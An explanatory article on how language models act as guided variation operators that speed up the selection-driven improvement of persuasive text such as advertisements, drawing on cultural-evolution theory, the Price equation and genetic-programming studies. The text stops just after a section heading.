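# How language models speed up the evolution of persuasive content

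## Variation, selection and copying in persuasive text

Persuasive text, such as an advertisement, a fundraising email or an election leaflet, aims to change what its readers believe or do. It can evolve much as living things do, through variation, selection and copying. A publisher tries several versions on an audience, keeps the one that draws the best response and builds new versions from it. Advertisers worked this way with printed coupons long before the internet, and online platforms made it routine because they record within hours who clicked on what. Language models, computer programs that learn from very large collections of text to produce new text, now supply new versions quickly and cheaply. How much they speed up the process depends on the quality of those versions and on how fast publishers can tell from readers' reactions which ones work.

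### One line through one round

An imaginary bicycle shop advertises with the line "Book your spring bike service today". Its marketer writes four alternatives, including "Is your bike ready for spring?" and "Your brakes have had a hard winter". Each of the five lines is a variant, one version of a text that competes with others for the same audience. The advertising platform shows each variant to 10,000 people and counts the clicks. The original gets 100 clicks, the line about brakes gets 140, and the other three fall in between. The click-through rate is the number of clicks divided by the number of times the advertisement appeared, so it is 1.0% for the original and 1.4% for the line about brakes.

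The click-through rate is this shop's selection signal, the measured reaction that decides which variants stay. The marketer drops the other four lines and writes new variants of the winner, perhaps "Your brakes have had a hard winter. Free check this week". A round is one pass of proposing, testing and keeping variants. An evaluation is the test of a single variant, so this round used five. Part of the gap between 1.0% and 1.4% may be luck, and the number of views needed to rule luck out limits how fast the process can go.

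A variation operator is whatever turns an existing variant into a new one. In the shop, it was a person writing new versions. Copying is easy to overlook because the platform reproduces the winning line letter for letter. People change a story as they retell it, but here the wording changes only when a person or a program writes the next batch.

### Blind and guided variation

The psychologist Donald Campbell gave this kind of process its best-known name, "blind variation and selective retention", in a 1960 paper on creative thought. Campbell argued that a real gain in knowledge has to go beyond what anyone could foresee, so people must try things and keep what works. Scholars argued over the word "blind" for decades. According to the review *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (2022), Campbell gave examples of blind variation where a definition was needed, never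 required the variations to be random, and later tried to replace "blind" with "unjustified", which did not catch on.

In *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited* (2009), the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner distinguishes between random, unjustified and undirected variation. Variation is random if all variants are equally likely, and unjustified if nobody knows in advance whether a variant will prove worthwhile. It is undirected, which is what biologists mean by "blind", if a variant's chance of arising does not depend on whether it would help. Kronfeldner borrows a formal test for directed variation from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Let *u* be the chance that version A changes into version *a*, and *v* the chance of the reverse change. The variation is directed only if *u* is greater than *v* because *a* is fitter than A.

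Changes to a text can be blind without being equally likely, as long as their likelihood doesn't depend on whether they make the text more persuasive. For example, a program might insert typing errors into the bicycle advertisement, usually by replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. It would turn "e" into "r" far more often than into "p", but its changes would still be blind because the layout of a keyboard has nothing to do with what makes people click.

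The biologists' sense of "blind" is the useful one for questions of speed, because it concerns how often helpful changes turn up. By the "unjustified" standard, almost every headline would count as blind, since no copywriter can be sure a headline will work before testing it.

Guided variation is change biased towards what is likely to help, and it comes in degrees. Kronfeldner calls the degree coupling, meaning the extent to which the factors that produce variants also select them. Variation is blind when there is no coupling, and selection would be unnecessary if coupling were total, because every new variant would already be right. Human invention falls in between. Kronfeldner's example is the chemist August Kekulé, who drew on his knowledge of chemistry both to propose that the benzene molecule forms a ring and to judge the idea afterwards. Similarly, a marketer who knows that cyclists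 worry about their brakes writes an advertising line around that worry, and the same worry later leads cyclists to click.

The term "guided variation" comes from Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who adapted the mathematics of population biology to culture in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), building partly on Campbell. In *Evolution* (2000), a later tribute to him, they describe culture as a system for inheriting acquired variation: others can imitate what one person worked hard to learn, with much less effort. Their use of "guided variation" is narrower than the everyday sense. Acerbi and Mesoudi explain in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what’s the fuss about?* (2015) that it covers the case in which individuals improve a practice through their own learning and others then copy it without any preference. Boyd and Richerson contrast it with content bias, where people adopt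 the existing variants they like without altering them. Content bias resembles natural selection and needs a varied pool to choose from, whereas guided variation works even if everyone starts out the same.

Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, simulated a population in which each member had a trait value between 0 and 100, with everyone starting near 10. In some runs, newcomers tended to copy the highest value around. In others, they copied anyone and then, on average, raised the value slightly. The population reached the top either way, but a larger population got there faster only when newcomers copied selectively. By analogy, testing fifty advertising lines instead of five would provide more variants to select from but wouldn't improve the average line.

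Guidance can also be wrong. Mesoudi cites a study of the sound holes in violins and their forerunners, which developed from round openings in the 10th century to the modern f-shape in the 18th. The changes were small enough to have come from accidental errors in manufacture, with makers copying the instruments that happened to sound better. In the early 19th century, two makers, Savart and Chanot, used the scientific principles of their day to create new designs, which sounded worse. Few people can work out by thought alone how the shape of a hole affects a violin's sound. Measurement is needed to find out whether anyone can work out what makes a stranger click.

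### Random edits, human writers and language models

Random edits are the closest thing to blind variation in text. A program might delete a letter, swap two words or replace a word with one from a dictionary. Nearly all such changes damage a sentence, because there are far more ways to write nonsense than to write something better. A milder form randomly combines parts written by a person, so that ten openings and ten offers make a hundred advertisements. A test that uses such a program as its "random" baseline therefore already includes a good deal of human guidance.

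Human writers routinely guide their changes. Kronfeldner reviews case histories and laboratory work on creativity and finds that prior knowledge narrows the search, so good guesses come up more often than they would by chance, and that experts usually outperform novices on problems that call for invention. Writers with such knowledge waste fewer tests, though they still can't foresee which changes will work.

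A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous body of human writing, and developers usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers. Both steps tilt its output towards wording that people have written, kept or liked. If the bicycle shop asks a model for fresh lines without giving it any earlier results, which is independent sampling, the only guidance comes from that training. If the shop also supplies last week's winner and the click counts and asks for rewrites, its own audience's reactions help shape the next batch. Building on winners in this way over many rounds is evolutionary search.

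Fluent rewriting is not necessarily guided toward improvement, though. Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021), in *Culture without copying or selection*, use the term "convergent transformation" for change that leans in a consistent direction without necessarily leading to improvement. In their example, "b" and "f" both become "p" when Hawaiian borrows English words, because Hawaiian phonology favours the change. A model that turns every draft into the same cheerful sentence with the same three adjectives would be doing something similar. Its changes would be far from random, but they could still be unrelated to what gets clicks.

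A model's proposals can therefore be compared with random edits or with a human marketer's work. Any model that writes grammatical English should beat random edits, so passing that test shows only that its proposals are better than chance. The second comparison is more relevant to the shop, which already had a marketer. A model that beats random edits a thousandfold may still improve on the marketer only in speed and volume, not in the quality of its lines.

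### Can guided variation be told apart from selection?

Some theorists doubt the distinction between guided and blind variation. Campbell argued that guidance is itself the product of past selection, since a writer's good guesses rest on earlier trials that trace back to blind ones. Kronfeldner accepts this history but doesn't think it removes the distinction. Past selection explains why the writer has the knowledge, but only coupling explains how that knowledge makes a good next line more likely. Kronfeldner adds that the two camps agree on most of the facts and are arguing over whether to describe them in Darwin's terms.

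For Acerbi and Mesoudi, whether a change counts as selection or as altered copying depends on what one counts. Suppose one person holds three ideas and a second person picks up only two of them, unchanged. Selection has dropped one idea and the other two have been copied faithfully if one counts ideas, but the second person is an altered copy of the first if one counts people. Similarly, when a three-sentence advertisement loses its weakest sentence, the change can be described as selection among sentences or as altered copying of the whole advertisement.

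The anthropologist Olivier Morin has a deeper objection. In *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, Morin (2016) argues that the guided-variation model assumes separate processes for inventing and copying, when people often use a single skill for both. Many errors in hand-copied manuscripts, for example, began as attempts at correction, and scribes used the same judgement whether they restored a garbled word or spoiled a correct one. Yet Morin concedes that the two accounts are often impossible to tell apart in the data. He cites his own study of painted portraits, in which painters came to show their sitters looking straight at the viewer. They may have copied the more successful portraits, or each may have shifted their own style.

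Experiments can sometimes separate the effect of selection from the effect of changes made in retelling. Acerbi and Mesoudi describe one by Eriksson and Coultas on disgusting stories. In one version, participants retold stories along a chain. In another, they could only choose whether to read a story and pass it on unaltered. Disgusting material survived better than mild material in both versions, but the mild material vanished completely only in the second. Acerbi and Mesoudi take this as a sign that selection had the larger effect.

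An online campaign is closer to that experiment than to the scribes. The platform's records can hold the parent line, every new line and the clicks on each, so an analyst can compare the average new line with its parent before any winner is picked. That difference measures guidance, and the gap between the average new line and the winner is due to selection and some luck. These records don't show any sorting done before the test. If a model drafts twenty lines and a program discards fifteen, the five that reach the public look like the output of a better writer. Recording that the discarding used computing and no human views matters more than deciding whether to call it variation or selection.

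### Persuasion, engagement and manipulation

Selection improves texts on whatever the signal measures, and a click is a narrow measure. Persuasion is a change in what people believe or choose. Engagement is attention that a platform can count, such as clicks or time spent. Manipulation is influence through deception or exploiting a weakness, such as a fear or a compulsive habit. It is defined by its means, so a manipulative text may persuade, engage, do both or do neither.

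The bicycle shop could run into all of these. "What your mechanic won't tell you about brakes" might get clicks from curious people who never book anything. "Free brake check, Saturday 9 to 12, Mill Lane" might get few clicks because readers already have the details and just turn up. "Only two places left", used when the diary is empty, is a lie that could raise both clicks and bookings. If the shop selects lines by clicks, bookings will rise only to the extent that the lines that get clicks also bring in customers, and the shop will select false lines wherever they get more clicks than true ones.

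Older cultural practices can also spread without helping people. Mesoudi reports laboratory work on blood-letting, a treatment that arose independently in many societies. People remembered stories about blood-letting better than matching stories about other therapies, and they sometimes turned accounts of accidental cuts into accounts of blood-letting as they passed them on. Neither effect depended on the treatment working, and blood-letting may well have added a risk of infection.

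A publisher who wants persuasion has to measure it, for example by surveying people who have read the text and comparing their opinions with those of people who read something else. Surveys cost more and take longer than counting clicks.

### Four units of speed

The adaptation rate is the improvement in the selection signal per round, per evaluation, per unit of computing or per day. All four units are in common use, and the ranking of methods can change with the unit. The invented figures below compare a human writer and two programs, each improving the shop's line. Each evaluation takes 10,000 views, and the platform supplies 100,000 views a day. The human writer also needs three days to write each batch, while the programs' writing time is negligible. Gains are in percentage points of click-through rate.

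| | Random phrase swaps | Human writer | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variants tested per round | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Days per round | 5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Computing per round | 1 unit | none | 100 units |
| Gain per round | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Gain per evaluation | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Gain per unit of computing | 0.20 | does not apply | 0.001 |
| Gain per day | 0.04 | about 0.03 | 0.20 |

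Randomly swapping phrases improves the advertisement most per round, but only because it uses ten times as many tests. It also gives the most improvement per unit of computing, since swapping phrases takes almost no computation. The human writer improves the advertisement most per test but least per day. Although the model's lines are slightly worse than the writer's in this example, the model improves the advertisement about six times as much per day.

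The best unit for measuring how fast persuasive text improves depends on which resource is scarce. A small charity with a short mailing list runs out of readers first, so the gain per evaluation matters most. A large platform with millions of views an hour may have to wait for new text, so the model's writing speed matters more. Computing matters most where software stands in for the audience, because a program can then score thousands of variants without showing any to a person. A claim that one method is "ten times faster" is therefore hard to interpret without the unit.

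## The mathematics of blind and guided variation

A campaign's gain in one round combines two effects: better lines take a larger share of the views, and new lines differ from the ones they came from. In 1970, George Price published an equation that separates the two. Biologists mostly apply it to genes, but it holds for anything with parents and descendants, including advertising lines.

### The Price equation

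The most common form of the equation is

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Suppose the bicycle shop has several lines in rotation. The variable z is whatever trait the shop wants to track, in this case each line's click-through rate. The average rate across all the shop's views is z̄, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one round to the next. A line's fitness, w, is the share of the next round's views that goes to the line and its rewrites, divided by the line's share in this round. The average fitness, w̄, is therefore 1. Δz is the difference between a line's click-through rate and the average rate of its descendants. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and click-through rate, which is positive if lines with higher click-through rates tend to gain views. E is the average over all lines, weighted by their views.

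Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, starts with the change in the average click-through rate, Σq′z′ − Σqz, where q is a line's share of the views, z is its click-through rate, and the prime marks the next round. Adding and subtracting Σq′z turns this into Σ(Δq)z + Σq′Δz. The first sum holds each line's click-through rate fixed and lets the shares change, while the second takes the new shares as given and lets the rates change. Substituting q′ = qw/w̄ gives the version with the covariance. The only unusual step is the labelling, in which q′ and z′ belong to the descendants of a given line, whatever those descendants look like.

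Suppose the shop starts with two lines that each get half the views. The original scores 1.0% and the line about brakes scores 1.4%, so the average is 1.2%. After the test, the marketer gives the line about brakes three quarters of the views, so its fitness is 1.5 and the original's is 0.5. The covariance is 0.10 percentage points, so the average would rise to 1.3% if the wording stayed the same. If the marketer also rewrites both lines and each rewrite does 0.1 points better than its parent, E(wΔz) adds another 0.10 and the average reaches 1.4%. If a program instead inserts typing errors that lower each line's score by 0.2 points, E(wΔz) is −0.20 and the average falls to 1.1%, even though the marketer gave the better line more views.

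*Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) calls the covariance the selection term and the rest the transmission term. The selection term equals the slope of fitness against the trait times the trait's variance. Selection therefore works only if the lines differ and the differences affect which lines the shop keeps. If all five lines in a test get 1.2%, the selection term is zero, however many people see them.

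Some biologists think the Price equation is empty. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's advice that the way to win is to score more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that this advice is useful to someone who doesn't yet know the aim of the game, and that the equation defines selection without predicting anything. The critics are right that it can't forecast a campaign. As Frank explains, it covers a single step, and following a population for longer requires extra assumptions about how fitness and copying will behave. A publisher can use it mostly in retrospect, to calculate exactly how much of last week's gain came from choosing and how much from writing.

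### What each source of variants does to the transmission term

In genetics the transmission term is usually close to zero, because cells copy DNA faithfully and mutations arise at random with respect to their effects (Nettle, 2020, *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*). A steady trend in a species is therefore good evidence of selection. This inference fails for culture, because people who pass on a song or a story alter it in consistent directions.

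Blind changes to a text keep the transmission term near zero if they make no difference to readers, as when a program swaps "begin" for "start". Most random edits make the text worse, so their term is negative. The exception is a text so bad that almost any change would improve it, but advertisers don't use such texts. Guided variation raises the term, and makes it positive once the average new line does better than its parent. This is hard to achieve when the parent has already won several rounds. A good copywriter's average rewrite of such a line may well do slightly worse than the original, but still far better than a random edit.

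The damage from blind editing also grows as a text improves. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, splits the transmission term into the plain average change and a part that depends on how the changes correlate with fitness. Suppose typing errors take 0.3 points off the line about brakes but only 0.1 off the weaker original, which has less to spoil. The plain average loss is 0.20 points, but the actual loss is 0.25 because three quarters of the next round's views go to descendants of the better line. The paper also shows that many methods for training neural networks fit this scheme, with a separate term for random noise, which averages zero and is used for exploration.

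Applying the equation to a language model's drafts requires deciding which text counts as a draft's parent. A draft draws on the line in the model's instructions, any other lines supplied with it, and an enormous number of training texts. Nettle repeats the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's warning that where there are too many parents there are no parents at all. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (Borgstede, 2025) extends the equation to cases in which descent is a matter of degree. An advertiser can usually treat the line that the writer or model was asked to improve as the only parent, and count whatever the model brings from its training as transmission. Frank points out in the 2012 paper that the equation holds however one assigns descendants to ancestors, but two analysts who choose different parents will report different amounts of guidance.

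### Two ways for a trait to spread

A simple case shows how differently the two terms behave over many rounds. Let some feature of a text, such as a question in the headline, be either present or absent, and let p be the proportion of texts that have it. If selection plays no part and each text without the feature acquires it with probability μ per round, then

Δp = μ(1−p)

If instead nobody alters any text, but texts with the feature leave 1+s copies for every copy that the others leave, then

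Δp = sp(1−p)/(1+sp)

These are the transmission and selection terms of the Price equation for a trait that takes only the values 0 and 1. The trait has variance p(1−p), the slope of fitness against it is s, and average fitness is 1+sp.

Mesoudi's online tutorial on simulating cultural evolution covers both biased change and selective copying. In Model 2, which simulates biased change, the trait rises steeply from nothing and then levels off in an r-shaped curve. It gets close to 100% after about 100 generations at μ = 0.05 and after about 50 at μ = 0.1. Population size makes little difference. Model 3 simulates selective copying with the formula Δp = sp(1−p) and produces an s-shaped curve. The trait spreads slowly at first because there are few examples of it to copy.

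With μ and s both set to 0.05, the two formulas give the following times.

| | Biased change | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | no text has the feature | 1 text in 10,000 has it |
| Rounds to reach 10% | 2 | 144 |
| Further rounds to reach 90% | 43 | 90 |
| Total | 45 | 234 |

Biased change gains most of its lead over selection while the feature is rare. If the feature starts at 10%, biased change is only about twice as fast. If it starts at zero, selection can't spread it, because selection can only multiply what already exists.

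The comparison favours biased change because it assumes weak selection. A value of 0.05 for s is reasonable for jokes or rumours that people pass on because they like them slightly better than others, but an advertiser can select much more strongly. If texts with the feature leave twice as many copies as the rest (s = 1), selection takes them from 1 in 10,000 to 90% in only 17 rounds. A marketer who gives every view to the winning line completes the spread in a single round. In a centrally run campaign, then, waiting for someone or something to write a good line usually takes longer than spreading it, and guidance shortens that wait.

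Blind change alone does not produce persuasive text. In *Model 2*, when a trait appears and disappears with equal probability, the proportion of the population with that trait settles at one half, whatever its starting value. With v possible forms, the proportion with each form settles at 1/v. An advertising line of forty characters has more possible forms than anyone could list, and nearly all of them are gibberish, so a text that undergoes only random edits ends up as gibberish.

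Selective choice and biased copying can each produce order without the other. Nettle cites two music experiments in which the material moved towards features that recur in human music. MacCallum and colleagues had the public choose among computer-generated tunes that were copied without bias, while Ravignani and Delgado had people reproduce what they heard along a chain, without choosing. An s-shaped curve doesn't show which process was at work. *Model 3* links the s-shaped spread of postage stamps across 37 countries to selective copying, but also notes that individuals who change independently can sometimes produce the same shape. An analyst who sees a slogan's use rise in an s-curve would still need to know who copied whom to identify the process.

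### Edits that only work together

The time blind search takes to find a better text depends mostly on whether improvements can arrive one at a time. Suppose three edits together would greatly improve the bicycle shop's advertisement: a riddle in the headline, its answer in the second line, and a button that refers to the answer. Suppose a random edit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing each of them. If the edits help only when all three are present, a single trial succeeds with probability 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, and the search takes a billion trials on average.

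If each edit helps by itself, the shop can keep the riddle once it turns up and go on looking for the other edits. *There's plenty of time for evolution* (Wilf and Ewens, 2010) compares the two cases to guessing a word of L letters from an alphabet of K. Guessing the whole word at once takes K^L rounds on average, but only about K log L if the guesser learns after each round which letters are right and keeps them. For three edits that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning up in a round, the paper's exact formula gives an average of 1,833 rounds. In the paper's own example, a word of 20,000 letters from an alphabet of 40 takes about 390 rounds when correct letters are kept, whereas guessing it all at once would take a number of rounds more than 30,000 digits long.

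Wilf and Ewens wrote to answer people who claim that evolution has not had enough time. Their model favours blind search by assuming that every correct step brings a visible reward and that wrong guesses do no harm. To match the model, the shop would also have to recognise each small improvement with certainty, which it can't do from real click counts.

In biology, epistasis means that the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present. *How Often Do Protein Genes Navigate Valleys of Low Fitness?* (2019) gives the basic example of two mutations that are each harmful alone but harmless together. Similarly, adding a riddle to a message without its answer may confuse people who would have clicked on the plain version. Selection would then remove each necessary edit when it appears without the other. According to *Evolutionary dynamics under phenotypic uncertainty* (2026), a population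 of near-identical members can cross such a valley of low fitness only if both mutations arise in the same generation, which is extremely rare, while a population that is already varied crosses it much more easily. A publisher who keeps only the current best version has the least varied population possible.

Guidance helps far more with coupled edits than with separate ones. For example, a writer or a model might have a 1 in 10 chance of making each of the three edits, while the random program has a 1 in 1,000 chance.

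| | Random edits (1 in 1,000 each) | Guided edits (1 in 10 each) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each edit helps alone | 1,833 trials | 18 trials | about 100 times |
| Two must arrive together, one helps alone | about 1 million | about 100 | about 10,000 times |
| All three must arrive together | 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 million times |

In every row, guidance makes each edit a hundred times more likely than it would be by chance. This reduces the number of trials by a factor of a hundred to a million, because the improvement multiplies across edits that have to occur together. Even these figures understate what a competent writer does, because someone who thinks of a riddle generally thinks of its answer too, so the edits are not independent. If the complete idea comes up once in 50 drafts, the search takes 50 trials on average. When models beat random mutation by an enormous factor, the size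 of that factor may therefore depend as much on how much the task's changes depend on each other as on the model. The factor should be modest for simple changes to a short line, such as trying another verb.

Running more blind searches in parallel does not solve the problem when many changes are coupled. In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) studied how long random mutation takes to find a genetic sequence with a new function when nothing rewards partial progress. Unless the target region is very broad, the time grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. Adding independent searches barely helps if they start far from the target. Most sequences in a four-letter alphabet differ from any given target in about three quarters of their positions, so random mutation tends to move a sequence that is close to the target back towards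 that distance. The time therefore grows exponentially even for a single search that starts only a few steps away.

In their analysis, a search can succeed in a feasible time if a process keeps generating new starting points close to the target. Most attempts still drift away from the target, but there are enough of them for one to reach it. They suggest that gene duplication has this role in nature. The closest thing in advertising is returning to a good draft for every new attempt, instead of piling edits on edits. A language model can supply many such starting points, provided that its drafts land near something that works.

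### Keeping the best of many drafts

Most campaigns test a batch of drafts and keep the best one. If the drafts' true click-through rates follow a normal distribution and the test ranks them perfectly, the winner's expected advantage over the average draft is 1.54 standard deviations for a batch of 10, 2.51 for a batch of 100 and 3.24 for a batch of 1,000. The first tenfold increase in batch size therefore adds about one standard deviation, and the second adds only about 0.7. Real tests are noisy, so the actual gains are smaller.

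The expected gain over the parent line is therefore

gain = m + cσ

where m is the average draft's difference from the parent, σ is the standard deviation of the drafts, and c is the factor for the batch size (1.54 for ten drafts, for instance). In the terms of the Price equation, m is transmission and cσ is selection. A writer can improve the outcome by raising m, so that the typical draft is better, or by raising σ, so that the drafts differ more in quality. The two are separate advantages, and which one is worth more depends on how many drafts the publisher can test. The invented operators below start from a line with a click-through rate of 1.0%. All the figures are in percentage points.

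| | Random edits | Cautious rewrites | Bold rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference from parent (m) | −0.30 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Spread (σ) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Expected gain from a single draft | −0.30 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Best of 10 | −0.15 | +0.18 | +0.21 |
| Best of 100 | −0.05 | +0.23 | +0.40 |
| Best of 1,000 | +0.02 | +0.26 | +0.55 |

A shop that can test only one draft should choose the cautious rewrites. From about seven drafts upwards the bold ones win, although most of them are worse than the line they would replace. The random edits need several hundred tests before their best is likely to match the parent. (The shop can always keep its old line, so a negative figure means a wasted round and not an actual loss.)

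A higher average also reduces the number of drafts that need testing. If a model's drafts are one standard deviation better on average than another source's, with the same spread, the model's best of 10 is about as good as the other source's best of 100. To match the model's best of 100, the other source would need more than 2,000 drafts. The saving grows with batch size because each further step into the tail of a bell curve takes more drafts than the last.

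Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, reached a similar formula from the Price equation while answering anthropologists who thought human copying too inaccurate for culture to improve. In their model, N people all try to imitate the most skilled person in the group, in hunting or arrow-making for example. The typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α, and the copies scatter with a spread β. The group's average skill then changes in each round by

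Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where ln N is the natural logarithm of N. Systematic error holds the group back, but scatter helps it, since a few people will surpass their model by luck and the others can then copy them. If the typical shortfall is three times the spread, a group of 10 slowly loses skill and a group of 12 slowly gains it. Henrich used the same reasoning to explain why Tasmanians lost complex tools over the last 8,000 years, after a sudden fall in population.

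Henrich and Boyd's formula rises faster with N than the figures for a normal distribution because they assume a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer upper tail. Under that distribution, every tenfold increase in the number of drafts adds the same 1.8 standard deviations. A publisher's gain from testing a thousand lines instead of ten therefore depends heavily on how often exceptional lines occur, which is hard to estimate from a small sample of drafts.

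A gain in one round also may not carry over to the next. *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem* (Altenberg, 1995) applies Price's result to genetic algorithms, programs that solve problems by mutating and recombining candidate solutions. Altenberg argues that the computer scientist John Holland's well-known theorem, which was supposed to explain why these programs work, has no bearing on how well they perform, and that its interpreters had assumed without saying so that good parents have good offspring. Without that link, breeding from the winner is no better than starting again. The link is usually checked with a simple correlation, but Altenberg gives counterexamples to this method and recommends looking at the whole range of offspring that parents of a given quality produce. In the formula above, that means measuring both m and σ, and measuring them again whenever the parent changes.

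### Guidance towards the wrong target

If a writer or a program consistently alters text in one direction, adaptation speeds up only if that direction is towards what readers respond to. Nettle simulated a case in which biased copying outweighed selection. In each of 20 generations, 1,000 singers learned from five singers of the previous generation. Singers with complicated, unpredictable songs had more prestige and attracted more learners, so selection favoured complexity. But the learners forgot some of the surprising passages and replaced them with something more obvious, so the songs became steadily simpler. The curve looked almost identical to those from two other simulations, one in which learners preferred simple songs and copied them without bias, and one in which they chose their teachers at random and simplified what they heard.

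The same can happen to an advertisement. Suppose lines that state a price leave 5% more copies per round than lines that don't, but the program rewriting them drops the price from 2% of the priced copies. While priced lines are rare, they multiply by 1.029 per round instead of 1.05, so they take about 160 rounds to grow from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, compared with 95 under selection alone. Their share eventually levels off at 58%. If the program drops the price from 5% of the priced copies, priced lines die out, even though every test correctly favours them.

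Testing more drafts can make up for rewrites that are worse on average, but only if the drafts vary enough. The bold rewrites in the table average 0.10 points below their parent, yet the best of ten beats it by 0.21. With the same average and a spread of only 0.05, the best of ten would score 0.02 points below the parent. A model that produces polished, near-identical lines in a style readers dislike would have this problem, and even with 100 drafts per round it would gain only about 0.03 points.

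## Language models compared with random mutation

Most direct comparisons between language models and random change come from genetic programming, where a program improves other programs by altering them, testing the results and keeping the best. The candidates are pieces of code or equations. A computer can usually score each one within seconds, so researchers can swap one way of altering them for another and measure the difference. The closest comparison in ordinary language uses prompts, the written instructions given to language models.

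### What goes into the prompt and what comes back

Hemberg, Moskal and O'Reilly (2024), in *Evolving Code with A Large Language Model*, break a model-based variation operator into three steps. A program writes a prompt, sends it to the model and checks the reply. Their demonstration searched for a formula to fit a set of numbers. Each prompt contained the parent formula, two example formulas, the permitted symbols, a required answer format and an instruction to "rephrase" the parent into a new formula. In one case the parent was (x0 × x1) + (1 − 0) and the model returned (x0 × x1) + 1. The new formula is simpler but gives the same results, so testing it would provide no new information.

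Many systems supply more information. *EvoMO-SR* (Rossetti, Bäck and colleagues, 2026) gives the model the meaning of each variable, the parent's error and the model's original explanation of the parent. It then asks the model either to refine the parent or to propose something completely different. The model must also explain each change, but its explanations aren't always right. In one published reply, it added a velocity term to a formula and described the result as a damped nonlinear oscillator with a driving force, although the formula was linear and had no driving force.

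Some replies are unusable, and systems handle them in different ways. If Hemberg and colleagues' program can't find a formula in the reply, it keeps the parent unchanged. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had models rewrite small programs that steer an agent around a grid. If a reply is malformed or uses a command that isn't permitted, their system sends it back to the model with the reason for the failure, up to five times, and then tries a second model.

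How a study handles invalid drafts affects how fair its comparison is. *STRIDE* (2026), a study of edits to molecules and other biochemical sequences, includes a baseline of one to three random edits. If the edits produce an impossible molecule, it counts as a failure and is not repaired. A model allowed five retries gets several drafts for every one that random editing gets. In advertising, such retries would use computing but no views, because a program can reject a line that is too long or states the wrong price before any reader sees it.

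Models are also slow compared with random mutation. In Hemberg and colleagues' demonstration, each run tested 300 formulas. Ordinary genetic programming took 0.10 seconds per run, while a version that used a model to write the first formulas, mutate them and combine them took 743 seconds, or about 2.5 seconds per formula. The delay matters when scoring is nearly instant, but an advertiser would hardly notice it. The bicycle shop's platform, for example, takes 2.4 hours to collect the 10,000 views for a single evaluation.

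### Five bugs in one step

According to Hemberg and colleagues, *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to use a language model as an evolutionary operator. The model had 300 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, which is very small by current standards. It had learned from changes that programmers saved on GitHub, a site for sharing code, each with a short note saying what the change was for. Given a file and a note, the model could predict the change a programmer would make. In their main experiment, Lehman and colleagues used such notes to control the size of mutations. For example, 30% of the prompts included a note asking for a "small change".

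They also compared the model directly with random mutation, on a program that adds four input bits and returns the remainder after division by two. They planted up to five bugs in the program. The first four each misnamed an input, such as "c1" for "b1", and the fifth changed the divisor from two to three. The model and random mutation each made many attempts to repair the program in a single step. Random mutation's success rate fell exponentially as bugs were added, and it failed in all 100,000 trials with five bugs. The model could still repair the program with all five, and its success rate dropped only when they added the fifth, which was a different kind of mistake.

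The gap was so wide because the program passes its tests only when every bug is fixed. As with the riddle and its answer, the edits had to arrive together, so random mutation's chance of success was the product of its small chances of making each edit. The model's fixes weren't independent, because it had learned from programmers' corrections, and a programmer who sees that a function takes in b1 to b4 but adds up c1 to c4 will correct all four names at once. The size of the gap depends on how many bugs the researchers planted, so the experiment can't provide a general speed-up factor.

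Lehman and colleagues helped random mutation by restricting it to swapping single elements, which suited these bugs, and by tuning its mutation rate by hand. But the model received the note "Fixed bugs" and could read a comment explaining what the program should return, and random mutation can't use either. In a second task, they changed up to two plus signs to minus signs in a quadratic formula, and the comment didn't say which signs were correct. The model again did better, and adding a second bug didn't lower its success rate.

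Repairing a program this way is more like proofreading than persuading. In the first task, the surrounding code largely determined the right answer, but nothing in "Book your spring bike service today" determines which line would get more clicks. The experiment also tested only single steps, so it measured how often a proposal succeeds rather than how fast a search improves.

### Searching for equations

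Rossetti and colleagues compared a language model's rewrites with random mutation in a complete search for an equation that fits a set of measurements, a task known as symbolic regression. In the language model version, a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, proposed ten equations in each of 100 rounds, and a separate program fitted the numerical constants. Random mutation instead cut out part of an equation and inserted a random new part. A third version alternated the two methods. The researchers ran each version five times on two simulated oscillators and found clearly better accuracy with the model's rewrites. The model could only refine existing equations in this test, because the researchers had switched off the instruction to propose something completely different.

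Their wider comparison suggests how large the advantage could be. It covers 44 physics problems and includes three conventional genetic-programming systems, each limited to 1,000 evaluations to match the number of equations the model-based system generated. On their error measure, 0 is a perfect fit and 1 is no better than always guessing the average. The average error was about 0.00006 for the model-based system and 0.04, roughly 700 times as much, for the best conventional one. The systems differ in more than their mutation operators, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the model's rewrites. Conventional systems also take little computing power and normally test far more than 1,000 equations. The 1,000 limit is still more relevant to advertising, because every test uses up some of the available readers.

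The model also had information that random mutation couldn't use. For the oscillators, the prompt described the physical system and labeled the numbers as positions or velocities. The test problems combined known formulas with invented terms so that a model couldn't simply recall the answer, but knowing what such equations usually look like still helps.

A good fit didn't guarantee the right equation. A conventional system did best on one of two measures of how closely the equations resembled the true physics formulas. LLM-SR, an older system based on a language model, was given the task of predicting an oscillator's acceleration, and in 6 of 20 runs its final equation used a numerical derivative. The best of these equations fitted almost perfectly because it calculated how fast the recorded velocity was changing, which is the definition of acceleration, but it didn't explain the forces involved.

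### A conventional search with a higher score

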